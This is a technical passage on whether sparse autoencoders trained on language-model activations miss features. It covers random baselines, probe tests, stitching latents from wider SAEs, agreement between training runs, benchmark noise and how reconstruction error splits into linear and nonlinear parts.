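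The synthetic data also lacks extremely rare features. SynthSAEBench's rarest features occur once in 2,000 samples, whereas the word-frequency threshold for the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE was about one in 12 million tokens. Even Korznikov and colleagues' rarest features, at about three in a million, are well above that threshold. These tests can show that SAEs fail to learn features that occur many times in training, but they provide little evidence about features with only a few dozen examples.

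Researchers can also measure agreement between training runs on a real model. In Choi and colleagues' synthetic data, methods whose dictionaries agreed more closely between runs also recovered the true directions better (correlation 0.90). On activations from two vision models and two language models, ConSDL's dictionaries agreed 17.6 percent better between runs than the average of six SAE types. But dictionaries can match between runs and still be wrong, since hedging may produce the same mixture of features in every run.

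### Random baselines on language models

When the true features are unknown, researchers usually judge SAEs by explained variance and by how well the latents perform on practical tests. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether an SAE could do well on these measures without learning much. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens, and compared them with three restricted versions. One froze its decoder directions at their random starting values, and another did the same with its encoder directions. The third, called "soft-frozen", let each decoder direction move but required it to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

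The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three runs. Probing measures how accurately the single best latent identifies a given concept, such as a profession or a programming language. Guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures whether changing latents alters one attribute of an entity, such as the country Paris is in, without altering its other attributes.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
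|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, so good scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found a model's features. But no single baseline matches fully trained SAEs on every metric. The random decoder comes closest on probing and the soft-frozen decoder comes closest on editing. Across two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, the fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, and significantly better probing and editing scores in about two thirds of them.

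The probing result casts the most doubt on the usual tests. With a random decoder, the score fell by only 0.03, and among tens of thousands of latents, one will often correlate with a given concept by chance. The encoder was still trained, however, so training could shape when each latent fired even though the decoder directions carried no information.

The soft-frozen SAE is less random than it sounds, because its latents can still partly match features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a feature's direction has practically no chance of lying within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of any latent's starting point, so no latent could match it exactly. But a latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can tilt until its cosine similarity is 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with the feature, which is far more than chance would produce in 2,304 dimensions. When the limit was tightened to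 0.95, which allows a similarity of at most about 0.31 in the same case, explained variance fell to 0.691, while the probing and editing scores fell only to 0.637 and 0.681. The two practical tests are therefore fairly insensitive to how closely latents can match features.

The researchers also scored how easy the latents were to interpret. GPT-4o-mini described what each latent responds to, and a second copy used the description to predict which of 100 text passages activate the latent. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88, but only about 30 percent of the latents with random encoder directions scored above 0.7. Random activation patterns are thus much harder to describe than learned ones. A high score means only that a latent fires on something describable, and the average leaves out features that have no latent.

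## Finding the missing features of a real model

Researchers can check an SAE trained on synthetic data against a known list of features. No such list exists for a language model, so they compare the SAE with something else that can detect features in the same layer, such as a classifier trained on labelled text, a wider SAE, or an SAE trained from different random weights. Any of these comparisons can reveal a feature that the SAE has missed, but it can also wrongly suggest that a feature is missing.

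### Probes for a known concept

To train a probe, researchers collect texts with and without some concept, run the language model on them and save the activations, often only those of the last token. They train a classifier on these activations and test it on new texts. If a linear classifier is accurate on the new texts, the layer holds information about the concept that a single direction can pick out. Researchers can then train the same kind of classifier on the SAE's best single latent, its best few latents or its reconstruction, and compare the scores.

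| Gap in score | What it suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Best single latent below raw activations | The concept has no dedicated latent | The concept combines several of the model's features, or some labels are wrong |
| Best single latent below best few latents | The concept is spread over several latents | The extra latents respond to accidental patterns in the dataset |
| Reconstruction below raw activations | The SAE has lost information about the concept | The raw probe relied on accidental patterns that the SAE leaves out |

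Suppose a linear probe scores each input by its dot product with a direction $w$. Its score on the reconstruction is

$$w\cdot\hat{x}=w\cdot b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_j z_j\,(w\cdot v_j)$$

where $z_j$ is the strength of latent $j$ and $v_j$ is its decoder column. Every active latent whose column points partly along $w$ affects the score, so the reconstruction can preserve a concept that has no latent of its own. Researchers can apply the probe they trained on raw activations, or train a new one on the reconstruction. If the old probe fails and the new one succeeds, the SAE has distorted the information without losing it. If both fail, the SAE has left out whatever the original probe relied on.

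Many studies score probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A high AUC is weaker evidence of a dedicated latent than it seems. A latent that fires on 80 percent of the texts with the concept, and on no others, would have an AUC of 0.9 despite missing a fifth of them. One that fires equally strongly on every text with the concept and on 1 percent of the others would have an AUC of 0.995. If the concept occurs on one token in 100,000 and the latent also fires on 1 percent of the other tokens, it fires wrongly about 1,000 times for every correct firing.

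### From probe loss to harmful intent

Gao and colleagues used an early version of the single-latent test in 2024. For each of 61 classification tasks, they trained a probe on every latent separately and recorded the lowest loss. On GPT-2 small, SAEs with more latents generally did better, while raising $k$ first improved the scores and then worsened them. On GPT-4, the scores improved during SAE training even though that training didn't use the labels.

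The baseline for these scores was the best single entry in the activation vector, not a probe on the whole vector, so the scores don't measure how much of the available information the best latent captured. The probes also used each latent's value before TopK selection. A latent could therefore score well even if it was rarely among the $k$ largest and so contributed little to the reconstruction.

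In a later study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used stronger baselines on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising the phrase "living room" to judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They tested Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five kinds of classifier trained on the model's raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

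The researchers chose the best method for each task on validation data and then measured its AUC on separate test data. When they added SAE probes to the options, they chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2 percent of datasets. They gave no consistent advantage with few training examples, classes of unequal size or wrong labels, and they often generalised worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts.

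On 60 of the datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues also tried SAE probes that used each latent's highest value over all tokens in a text. These probes won 19.6 percent of the time against baselines that saw only the last token, but only 8.7 percent of the time against baselines that could also use earlier tokens.

These comparisons tested whether SAEs are useful, so they do not count missing features. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even the model's true features might offer only a small advantage over ordinary probing. But if a concept is a single feature with a good latent of its own, that latent should detect it about as well as a probe on the raw activations. If even the best latent does much worse, the feature's latent is missing or faulty, or the labels describe something other than a single feature.

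These cases can be hard to tell apart. For example, one latent had an AUC of 0.99 for the phrase "living room" in English but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. When they tested it on translations of the phrase into 15 languages, it fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one. The latent may represent the English phrase rather than the general concept of a living room, a difference that tests on English text alone would miss. If so, any feature the model has for the general concept still lacks a latent.

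A high score can also come from a chance pattern in the dataset. One latent distinguished AI-written text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop, while human texts more often ended in a space.

Wrong labels can make a good latent look poor. On a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a latent that seemed to respond to bad grammar had an AUC of only 0.76. When three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote contradicted the original label for 25 percent of them. On those disputed sentences, the latent matched the new labels far more often than logistic regression did. The new labels may contain mistakes too, but the original ones made this latent look worse than it was.

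In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) on Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. On new kinds of jailbreak, ordinary linear probes on the whole activation were nearly perfect, and probes on a few interpretable SAE latents did worse. The team had expected the SAE probes to depend less on accidental patterns. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

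A single missing "harmful intent" feature is only one possible explanation for this result. Harmful requests can concern anything from weapons to fraud, and a probe on the whole activation can combine many weak cues that a probe on a few latents cannot use. If a probe on the reconstruction matched the probe on raw activations, the SAE would still contain the information, spread over many latents. If it did much worse, the SAE would have lost some of the information.

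### Inserting latents from a wider SAE

Researchers can also look for missing features without naming any concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAE stitching, which copies a latent, with its encoder and decoder, from a wide SAE into a narrower one trained on the same layer. The researchers then measure whether the narrow SAE's reconstruction error rises or falls. A fall suggests the latent supplies something the narrow SAE lacked, and a rise suggests it duplicates something already there.

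A short calculation shows what counts as missing in this test. Let $r=x-\hat{x}$ be the narrow SAE's error on some token, and let the copied latent fire at strength $z$ along a direction $d$ of length 1. The squared error changes by

$$\|r-zd\|^2-\|r\|^2=z^2-2z\,(d\cdot r)$$

If the latent reconstructs a feature of strength $a$ exactly and the narrow SAE supplies none of it, adding the latent reduces the error by $a^2$. Averaged over all tokens, this reduction is the feature's error contribution, $p\,\mathbb{E}[a^2]$. If the narrow SAE already supplies a share $s$ of the feature's strength, the error changes by $(2s-1)a^2$, so it falls if $s$ is less than half and rises if $s$ is more than half. A latent can therefore pass the test even if the narrow SAE already supplies 40 percent of its feature.

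Testing every combination of latents would take too much computing power, so Leask and colleagues first sorted the wide SAE's latents by direction. For each one, they found the highest cosine similarity between its decoder column and any decoder column in the narrow SAE. They called latents below a threshold novel and those above it reconstruction latents, which represent much the same information as latents in the narrow SAE. The threshold was 0.7 for SAEs on GPT-2 small and 0.4 for those on Gemma 2 2B.

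Bussmann and Leask called the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrary in an earlier post, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, but it is close to what the calculation predicts. If one latent in the narrow SAE has cosine similarity $c$ to the copied latent and fires at the best strength for the same feature, it supplies a share $c^2$ of that feature. This share reaches one half when $c$ is about 0.71. At 0.4, a single latent supplies only 16 percent, so the lower threshold for Gemma would make sense if several latents in the narrow SAE typically share a feature. Just over three such latents would supply half if their columns were perpendicular.

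The table shows the effect of copying each latent of a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents, one at a time, into an SAE with 768.

| Highest similarity to the narrow SAE | Latents that lower the error | Latents that raise the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less (novel) | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 (reconstruction) | 281 | 598 |

The similarity threshold classifies 657 of the 1,536 latents (43 percent) as novel, but 909 (59 percent) lowered the error. The post's introduction gives about 35 percent for novel latents, which doesn't match the post's own counts. The threshold correctly predicts whether the error rises or falls for about 80 percent of latents, so it is useful for sorting them but can't replace measuring the error.

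Adding all 657 novel latents to the narrow SAE at once lowered its error by almost 10 percent. The wide SAE's error was 18 percent lower than the narrow one's, so the novel latents alone accounted for roughly half of the improvement. To add the remaining latents, the researchers grouped latents with a similarity above 0.7 across the two SAEs, then replaced the narrow SAE's latents in each group with the wide SAE's. Most swaps slightly raised the error but reduced the number of active latents. Much of the added width therefore went into describing the same information more sparsely.

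Random differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the novel latents. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of equal width, 94 percent of latents had a counterpart above the threshold, versus 57 percent here.

One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". Its closest counterpart in the narrow SAE responds to words such as "suggest" and "note", and has a similarity of only 0.35 to it. The narrow SAE's squared error is 0.589 higher on tokens where the "make sure" latent fires than on other tokens. In the wide SAE, the difference is 0.293. The latent seems to represent something the narrow SAE mostly missed, although the wide SAE also reconstructs those tokens less accurately than others.

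The similarity test can misclassify a combination of old features as a new one. Suppose the narrow SAE has perpendicular latents for "blue", "square" and "large", and the wide one has a latent for "large blue square" that adds all three directions equally. The wide latent's similarity to each of the three is 0.58, so it counts as novel even though the narrow SAE already reconstructs large blue squares perfectly. Copying the latent into the narrow SAE would reveal the mistake, because the reconstruction error would rise.

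Leask and colleagues found evidence of such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder columns of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each column. It split the column for "Albert Einstein" into parts that included scientists, famous people and words starting with a capital E. On average, the second SAE's latents explained only 55 percent of the variance in the columns, so they missed much of what distinguished the original latents.

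Stitching is also less informative about rare features, because their latents hardly change the average error. Averaging the change only over tokens where the latent fires would make its effect easier to detect. Stitching needs a wider SAE for comparison, so it cannot find features that the widest available SAE lacks.

### Comparing training runs

Training a second SAE of the same width from different random weights can also reveal missing features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the latents one to one, much as Song and colleagues did, but did so twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity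 of at least 0.7, and as an orphan otherwise.

Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M shared only 42 percent of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30 percent. The researchers then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. On average, about 35 percent of the latents in each of the nine runs had no counterpart in any of the other eight, so the nine runs contained more than 100,000 latents that appeared in only one run.

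About 35 percent of latents failed to appear in any of eight further runs. If every latent had the same 42 percent chance of recurring in each run, only about 1 percent would have failed to appear, which suggests that some latents recur almost every time and others almost never. Paulo and Belrose found that a power law that levels off above zero fitted the curve of unmatched latents much better than one that falls to zero. If that trend continues, some latents will have no counterpart however many runs are added.

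Many orphans seemed meaningful. In one run, a latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model's description of it scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting which passages activated it. Its partner in the other run had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and fired on short groups of characters inside longer words. Latents that appeared in more runs generally had better descriptions, but many that appeared in only one run also had descriptions that scored well.

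The shares depend on the kind of SAE. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more between runs than TopK SAEs, which probably helps explain why the GPT-2 SAEs in the stitching study agreed so well. Different matching rules are a less likely explanation, since Paulo and Belrose got almost the same share when they paired each latent with its nearest counterpart. In their TopK SAEs, more latents or a higher $k$ lowered the overlap, and longer training raised it.

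Two runs may represent the same information with different directions, so an orphan in one run may not be a feature that the other missed. Suppose a feature occupies four dimensions. One run uses four perpendicular directions, and the other uses four perpendicular directions that are each a sum of the first run's four, with weights of equal size and varying sign. Every cosine similarity between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5, so all eight latents are orphans, even though both sets span the same four dimensions.

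Recent evidence suggests this is common. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar one in another run. Stable latents carried most of the information that mattered for reconstruction and for the language model's predictions. Unstable latents had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording. In synthetic data, the SAEs recovered the same low-dimensional spaces in different runs but divided them into different latents.

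Seed matching alone therefore overstates how many features a run has missed. Stitching could help by copying an orphan from one run into a second and measuring the change in error. The error falls if the second run had supplied less than half of what the orphan adds, while a rise means the second run had probably represented the same information with different latents. The change in average error would again be small for orphans that fire rarely, as many unstable latents do.

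### How reliable the scores are

Even a well-designed comparison can mislead if its score varies between measurements. Chanin tested six scores from SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE benchmarks. Two of the six come from probe tests that use only a few latents. The original version uses five datasets, and the other is based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks. Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. The last column shows how far apart the scores of two SAEs, each measured once, would need to be for the difference to be considered reliable.

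| Probe test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| 5 datasets, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

With the same SAE, going from one latent to five raised accuracy by 0.130 in the first test but only 0.037 in the second, so how widely concepts seem to be spread over latents depends heavily on the choice of concepts and the details of the probe. The low noise also applies only to the average over many tasks, which matters when researchers want to know whether one particular concept has a latent. If the noise in each of the 113 tasks were independent and equally large, the standard deviation for a single concept would be about ten times higher, or roughly 0.01 with one latent.

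Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents on SynthSAEBench to check whether probe scores reflect feature recovery. Each probe predicted whether a known feature was present. For the 4,096 most frequent features, the ranking of SAEs by one-latent accuracy had a correlation of 0.70 with their ranking by match in direction, but only 0.31 with their ranking by F1. The correlation with F1 is probably lower partly because F1 counts a latent's weak false firings, which a probe can ignore.

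With 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, although its average match in direction was only 0.56 to 0.79. A high score with many latents therefore shows that they contain the information, but it is weak evidence that any one of them is dedicated to the feature.

Two other SAEBench scores did much worse. Spurious correlation removal measures how much bias a classifier trained on biased data loses when researchers switch off certain latents. At its usual setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than an artificial SAE that contained the correct features and detected them perfectly. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether switching off latents damages the probe for one class without damaging the probes for related classes. At its usual setting, it had almost no correlation with the match in direction. When researchers switched off 500 latents, both scores fell as SAEs on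 Gemma 2 2B trained for longer. Chanin recommends against using either score.

Even the better scores were poor at distinguishing similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B, with three random seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores separated the variants clearly enough to rule out chance. Four of those were basic reconstruction measures, and two were the one-latent and five-latent probe tests on 113 tasks. On several other scores, a different variant came first for each seed. A small improvement in one training run is therefore poor evidence that a new design recovers more features.

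### Gaps that nobody looked for

Even a reliable score on a fixed set of tasks covers only the concepts in that set. Gao and colleagues saw this as a major limitation of their probe loss, because the loss relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks include recognising places in Manhattan, Brooklyn and the Bronx, but not Queens or Staten Island. An SAE without a latent for Queens might score the same on these tasks as an SAE with one. Lists of concepts have the same problem, however carefully someone checks each entry.

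Probe tasks may also miss the rare features that wider SAEs add. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, width made little difference to the scores. Leask and colleagues trained one-latent probes for eight datasets on GPT-2 SAEs, and accuracy rose with width on only some of them. The concept lists for Claude 3 Sonnet included very rare words, and wider SAEs had latents for more of them. The difference may be that probe datasets need many labelled examples, so they tend to cover common concepts, such as sentiment or a text's language, that a narrow SAE may already represent.

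Stitching and seed matching don't need a list of concepts, but they can find only features that some SAE has already learned. If a feature is too rare for any SAE trained on a layer to learn, a probe can find it only if someone thinks to collect examples. The feature still adds to the reconstruction error whenever it occurs, so the remaining option is to look for it in the error.

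## What the remaining reconstruction error contains

An SAE's error on a token, $e=x-\hat{x}$, contains features that have no latent, the SAE's mistakes on features that do have one, and perhaps activity that no small set of directions can describe.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write the error as a sum of these parts. Lightly adapted, their formula for an SAE with latents for the first $m$ features is

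$$e=\underbrace{\sum_{i\le m}\big(f_i d_i-\hat f_i\hat d_i\big)}_{\text{introduced error}}+\underbrace{\sum_{i>m} f_i d_i}_{\text{missing features}}+\underbrace{r}_{\text{dense part}}$$

The hats mark the SAE's strengths and directions. A latent introduces error if it fires on the wrong tokens, has a slightly wrong direction, or fires too weakly, as latents do under an L1 penalty. The dense part is anything that is not a sparse sum of directions, such as random noise.

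Researchers can't identify the source of a reconstruction error from a single token. An error of length 1 along some direction could come from a missing feature of strength 1, or from a feature of strength 4 whose latent supplied only 3. They therefore look at how the error varies across many tokens and SAEs of different widths.

### How much error rare features can hold

Suppose all features are perpendicular and equally strong, and an SAE has one latent for each of the million most frequent features. The table gives the error from the remaining features as a fraction of the error if no feature had a latent, for two rates at which frequency might fall with rank $i$.

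| Features in the network | Share if frequency falls as $i^{-1.1}$ | Share if frequency falls as $i^{-1.5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 6% | 0.05% |
| 1 billion | 13% | 0.07% |
| No limit | 24% | 0.08% |

The slope affects total error far more than the number of features does. At the steeper slope, going from 9 million missing features to 999 million adds only about 0.02 percentage points. Total error is therefore a poor measure of how many features an SAE has missed.

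A great many features may have no latent of their own. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argued that rare features may be the "dark matter" of neural networks. The widest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, which he credits with 13 million features, had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops in the city and could answer questions about street intersections. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, the model should have at least a hundred times as many features. Features for individual people or memorised passages of text could add many more.

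Olah suggested that these rare features could be the vast majority of all features, although each matters less because it seldom occurs. Features below some frequency might be impossible to find without a much more efficient method. The argument, like the search for London boroughs, is only indirect evidence, because both rely on what the model can answer.

Even if Olah is right about the number, rare features need not account for much of the error. Suppose the network has 1.3 billion equally strong features and the SAE represents the 13 million most frequent. By the same calculation, the missing features would account for about 8 percent of the total error contribution at a slope of $i^{-1.1}$ and 0.02 percent at $i^{-1.5}$. At $i^{-0.74}$, the slope Michaud and colleagues measured among latents, they would account for about 70 percent. But the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least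 65 percent of the variance, so a slope that shallow is inconsistent with 1.3 billion features unless the rare ones are weaker or other latents partly reconstruct them.

### The constant in the scaling law

If missing features caused all the error, and their frequencies kept falling as a power law, the error of ever wider SAEs would approach zero. Gao and colleagues instead needed a constant to fit their measurements well. Their formula for TopK SAEs on GPT-4, with $n$ latents of which $k$ fire on each token, is

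$$L(n,k)=e^{-0.50+0.26\ln k-0.017\ln n-0.042\ln k\,\ln n}+e^{-1.32-0.085\ln k}$$

The second term does not depend on width. With 16 million latents and $k=128$, the formula gives an error of about 0.23 of the variance, of which the second term contributes 0.18. Most of the remaining error would therefore stay no matter how many latents researchers added. The second term falls slowly as more latents fire, from about 0.20 at $k=32$ to 0.18 at $k=128$.

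Gao and colleagues had not expected a constant term in the error. They suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure, with unstructured noise as the extreme case. An SAE reconstructs noise poorly because no small set of directions recurs in it. When they trained SAEs on Gaussian noise, the error fell with width at an exponent of about −0.04, compared with −0.26 on activations from GPT-2 small. Doubling the width therefore removed about 3 percent of the error on noise and 16 percent on real activations. Noise mixed into the activations would add error that looks almost constant over the widths researchers can test.

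The constant cannot be a lower bound on the error at every width. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything with one active latent per token by having a latent for every direction. Its error would be zero, but it would be useless for interpretation. Shi and colleagues also caution that the constant comes from extrapolating a fitted curve beyond the measured widths, and does not prove that any error is irreducible.

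### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues tried to find out what the error contains by predicting it from the original activation. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activations from 300 passages. They fitted each prediction on 150,000 of these and tested it on the rest. They scored each prediction by $R^2$, the share of the variation it explains.

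They first predicted the squared length of the error as a weighted sum of the activation's entries. This explained between 70 and 95 percent of the variation in most SAEs. Predictions from the token, the length of the activation, the number of active latents or the language model's loss did much worse, except in the first few layers.

A weighted sum of the activation's entries can predict the squared length of the error if the error consists of missing features. Suppose two features with perpendicular unit directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ have no latent, and their strengths are always 3 and 4 when they are present. If all other features are perpendicular to these two, the dot product of the activation with $3d_1+4d_2$ is 9 when only the first feature is present and 25 when both are. These values equal the squared length of the error. The high $R^2$ is therefore consistent with missing features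 making up much of the error, though other explanations could fit too.

Next, the researchers predicted the whole error vector by multiplying the activation by a matrix $B$. They chose the matrix that gave the best prediction, and split the error accordingly:

$$e=\underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}}+\underbrace{(e-Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

The linear part explained between 15 and 72 percent of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. Its cosine similarity with the activation was about 0.5. If the SAE had merely scaled every activation down, the similarity would have been near 1, so the linear part was more than a correction for latents that fire too weakly.

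Engels and colleagues think the linear error consists mostly of missing features and the dense part, while the nonlinear error is mostly introduced by the SAE. To check this, they treated an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations, so they knew which directions each one contained. They then removed some latents and added noise to both the activations and the reconstructions. Their estimate of the dense part had a correlation of 0.98 with the activation noise, and their estimate of the introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the reconstruction noise.

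But the method failed on another kind of artificial data, built from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. Removing features changed the nonlinear error even with no added noise. This can happen in the smallest case of superposition, where two features share one dimension, so that $x=f_1-f_2$. If the SAE has a latent only for the first, the error is $-f_2$. This error comes entirely from a missing feature, but the best linear readout recovers only half of its variance, so the other half counts as nonlinear error. Some of the nonlinear error in language models may therefore come from missing features that overlap with represented ones.

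### What happens as the SAE gets wider

Engels and colleagues compared seven SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, each with about 60 active latents per token. They fitted the unexplained share of the variance with the curve $0.186+2.708\,W^{-0.317}$, where $W$ is the width. The nonlinear error stayed close to 0.122 of the variance at every width. The table applies these two fits to three of the widths.

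| Latents | Total unexplained | Nonlinear error | Linear error that more width would not remove | Error that more width would remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.122 | 0.064 | 0.125 |
| 131,072 | 0.251 | 0.122 | 0.064 | 0.065 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.122 | 0.064 | 0.033 |

Engels and colleagues attribute the last column to missing features. On that reading, missing features cause about 40 percent of the narrowest SAE's error and 15 percent of the widest one's. The same pattern appeared on individual tokens. Wide and narrow SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly, and the linear error on those tokens shrank with width while the nonlinear error hardly changed. In some other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, but those layers had fewer SAEs to compare.

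The last column probably understates the missing features, because it includes only those that would eventually be captured if the fitted curve continued. The constant is also hard to estimate from a 64-fold range of widths. A power law without a constant, drawn through the fitted values at the two ends, has an exponent of about −0.084. At 131,072 latents, in the middle of the range, it gives 0.261, while the fitted curve gives 0.251. If feature frequencies fell as $i^{-1.084}$, missing features of equal strength could produce the power law without a constant on their own. The case for a constant in these SAEs therefore depends on a difference of about 0.01, although Gao and colleagues found a constant independently.

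A better encoder changes the constant too. Engels and colleagues kept the SAEs' decoder directions and the number of active latents the same, but used a slower procedure, gradient pursuit, to choose the active latents and their strengths on each token. This lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent and the fitted constant from 0.186 to 0.136. At least part of the constant therefore seems to depend on how the SAE chooses its latents, not only on what the activations contain. The nonlinear error fell only slightly, from 0.122 to 0.117, so a weak encoder probably does not cause most of it.

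### How different the two parts are

If the linear error contains more missing features than the nonlinear error, a new SAE should learn more features from it. Engels and colleagues trained one SAE on each error from the same Gemma 2 9B SAE, which had about 16,000 latents. The SAE trained on the linear error left 54 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 59 percent for the one trained on the nonlinear error. Descriptions of the linear-error SAE's latents were also about 5 percentage points better at predicting when those latents fire.

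The differences are consistent with the hypothesis but small. The second SAE still explained 41 percent of the nonlinear error, so this error also contains patterns that a sparse dictionary can capture. These could be missing features, or mistakes that the original SAE makes whenever certain latents fire.

SAE reconstructions from the previous layer, and from the attention and feed-forward blocks between the two layers, predicted between 4 and 14 percent of the nonlinear error. The layer's own reconstruction predicted about half, but Engels and colleagues warn that this is partly automatic, because nonlinear error is defined using that reconstruction.

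### Which missing features stay in the error

An SAE's training text affects which features end up in its error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares SAEs trained on clinical text with Gemma Scope SAEs, which cover text of all kinds. On Gemma 2 9B, the clinical SAEs left less error, and a linear map could predict less of it. The allocation rule predicts this, because medical features are more frequent in clinical text. The result also supports the view that much of the linearly predictable error consists of features an SAE could learn.

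Some features cannot remain entirely in the error, however rare they are. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives a condition for dictionaries that are trained with an L1 penalty and use the best possible latent strengths on every input. Training will make any slight change to a latent's strengths that lowers the loss. A missing feature therefore stays out of a latent perpendicular to it only if the feature is sometimes present and sometimes absent while that latent is inactive.

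A feature for labradors fails this condition if the dictionary has a latent for dogs, because the dog latent is active whenever a labrador appears. The best dictionary must then mix some of the labrador direction into the dog latent, even if the two directions are perpendicular. This mixing, called feature hedging, leaves only part of the labrador feature in the error. A feature that occurs independently of the latents can stay entirely in the error. The condition loosens as the penalty grows, because responding to the missing feature would make the latent fire more strongly and so increase the penalty.

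Dorrell checked a related condition on GPT-2 small SAEs trained on web text. On computer code, the clearest violations came from latents that fired on whitespace but had represented formatting or single bytes in the training text. An SAE with suitable latents for code could have reconstructed some of what these latents missed. The condition assumes an ideal encoder, so a real SAE may leave features in the error for other reasons.

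### What the error does to the model's output

Researchers can measure the effect of the error by replacing the activation with the reconstruction and running the rest of the language model on it. When Gao and colleagues did this with their SAE of 16 million latents, GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, tested whether SAE errors do more harm than their size would suggest by replacing activations in GPT-2 small with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. In every layer, the reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did. Latents that fire too weakly did not explain the difference. The difference was smaller, and sometimes absent, in SAEs trained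 on the outputs of attention layers.

Gurnee concluded that SAE errors are systematic, and that lowering reconstruction error might not make SAEs more faithful to the model. But random noise tends to do little harm because it spreads evenly over all directions, including many that the model hardly uses, whereas a missing feature lies along a direction that the model may depend on. Later work by Stefan Heimersheim with Jake Mendel and with Daniel Lee, which Engels and colleagues cite, replaced the random direction with the difference between two real activations. Compared with these changes, SAE errors were not unusually harmful. The original result therefore shows that SAE errors resemble ordinary changes in activations more than they resemble noise.

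Engels and colleagues also added the linear and nonlinear errors back to the reconstruction, one at a time, and measured how much the model's predictions recovered. Each error restored roughly as much as expected from its size, with the linear error perhaps restoring slightly more. The nonlinear error therefore affects the model's output even if it contains few missing features, because a distorted feature can disrupt later layers as much as a missing one.

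*What is the functional role of SAE errors* traces which latents Gemma 2 2B uses to match a verb to its subject across a relative clause. Removing the SAE errors destroyed the model's performance, but restoring a small group of latents in the later middle layers repaired it completely. The researchers suggest that the errors carry features the model builds up gradually over several layers, which an SAE trained on one layer might miss. They tried to test this with an SAE that covers several layers at once, but did not get past training it. A commenter on the post suggests a simpler explanation. If the repair needs only the nonlinear error, the errors may just cancel the SAE's own distortions. Separating the linear and nonlinear parts of the error in the same experiment would help decide between these explanations.

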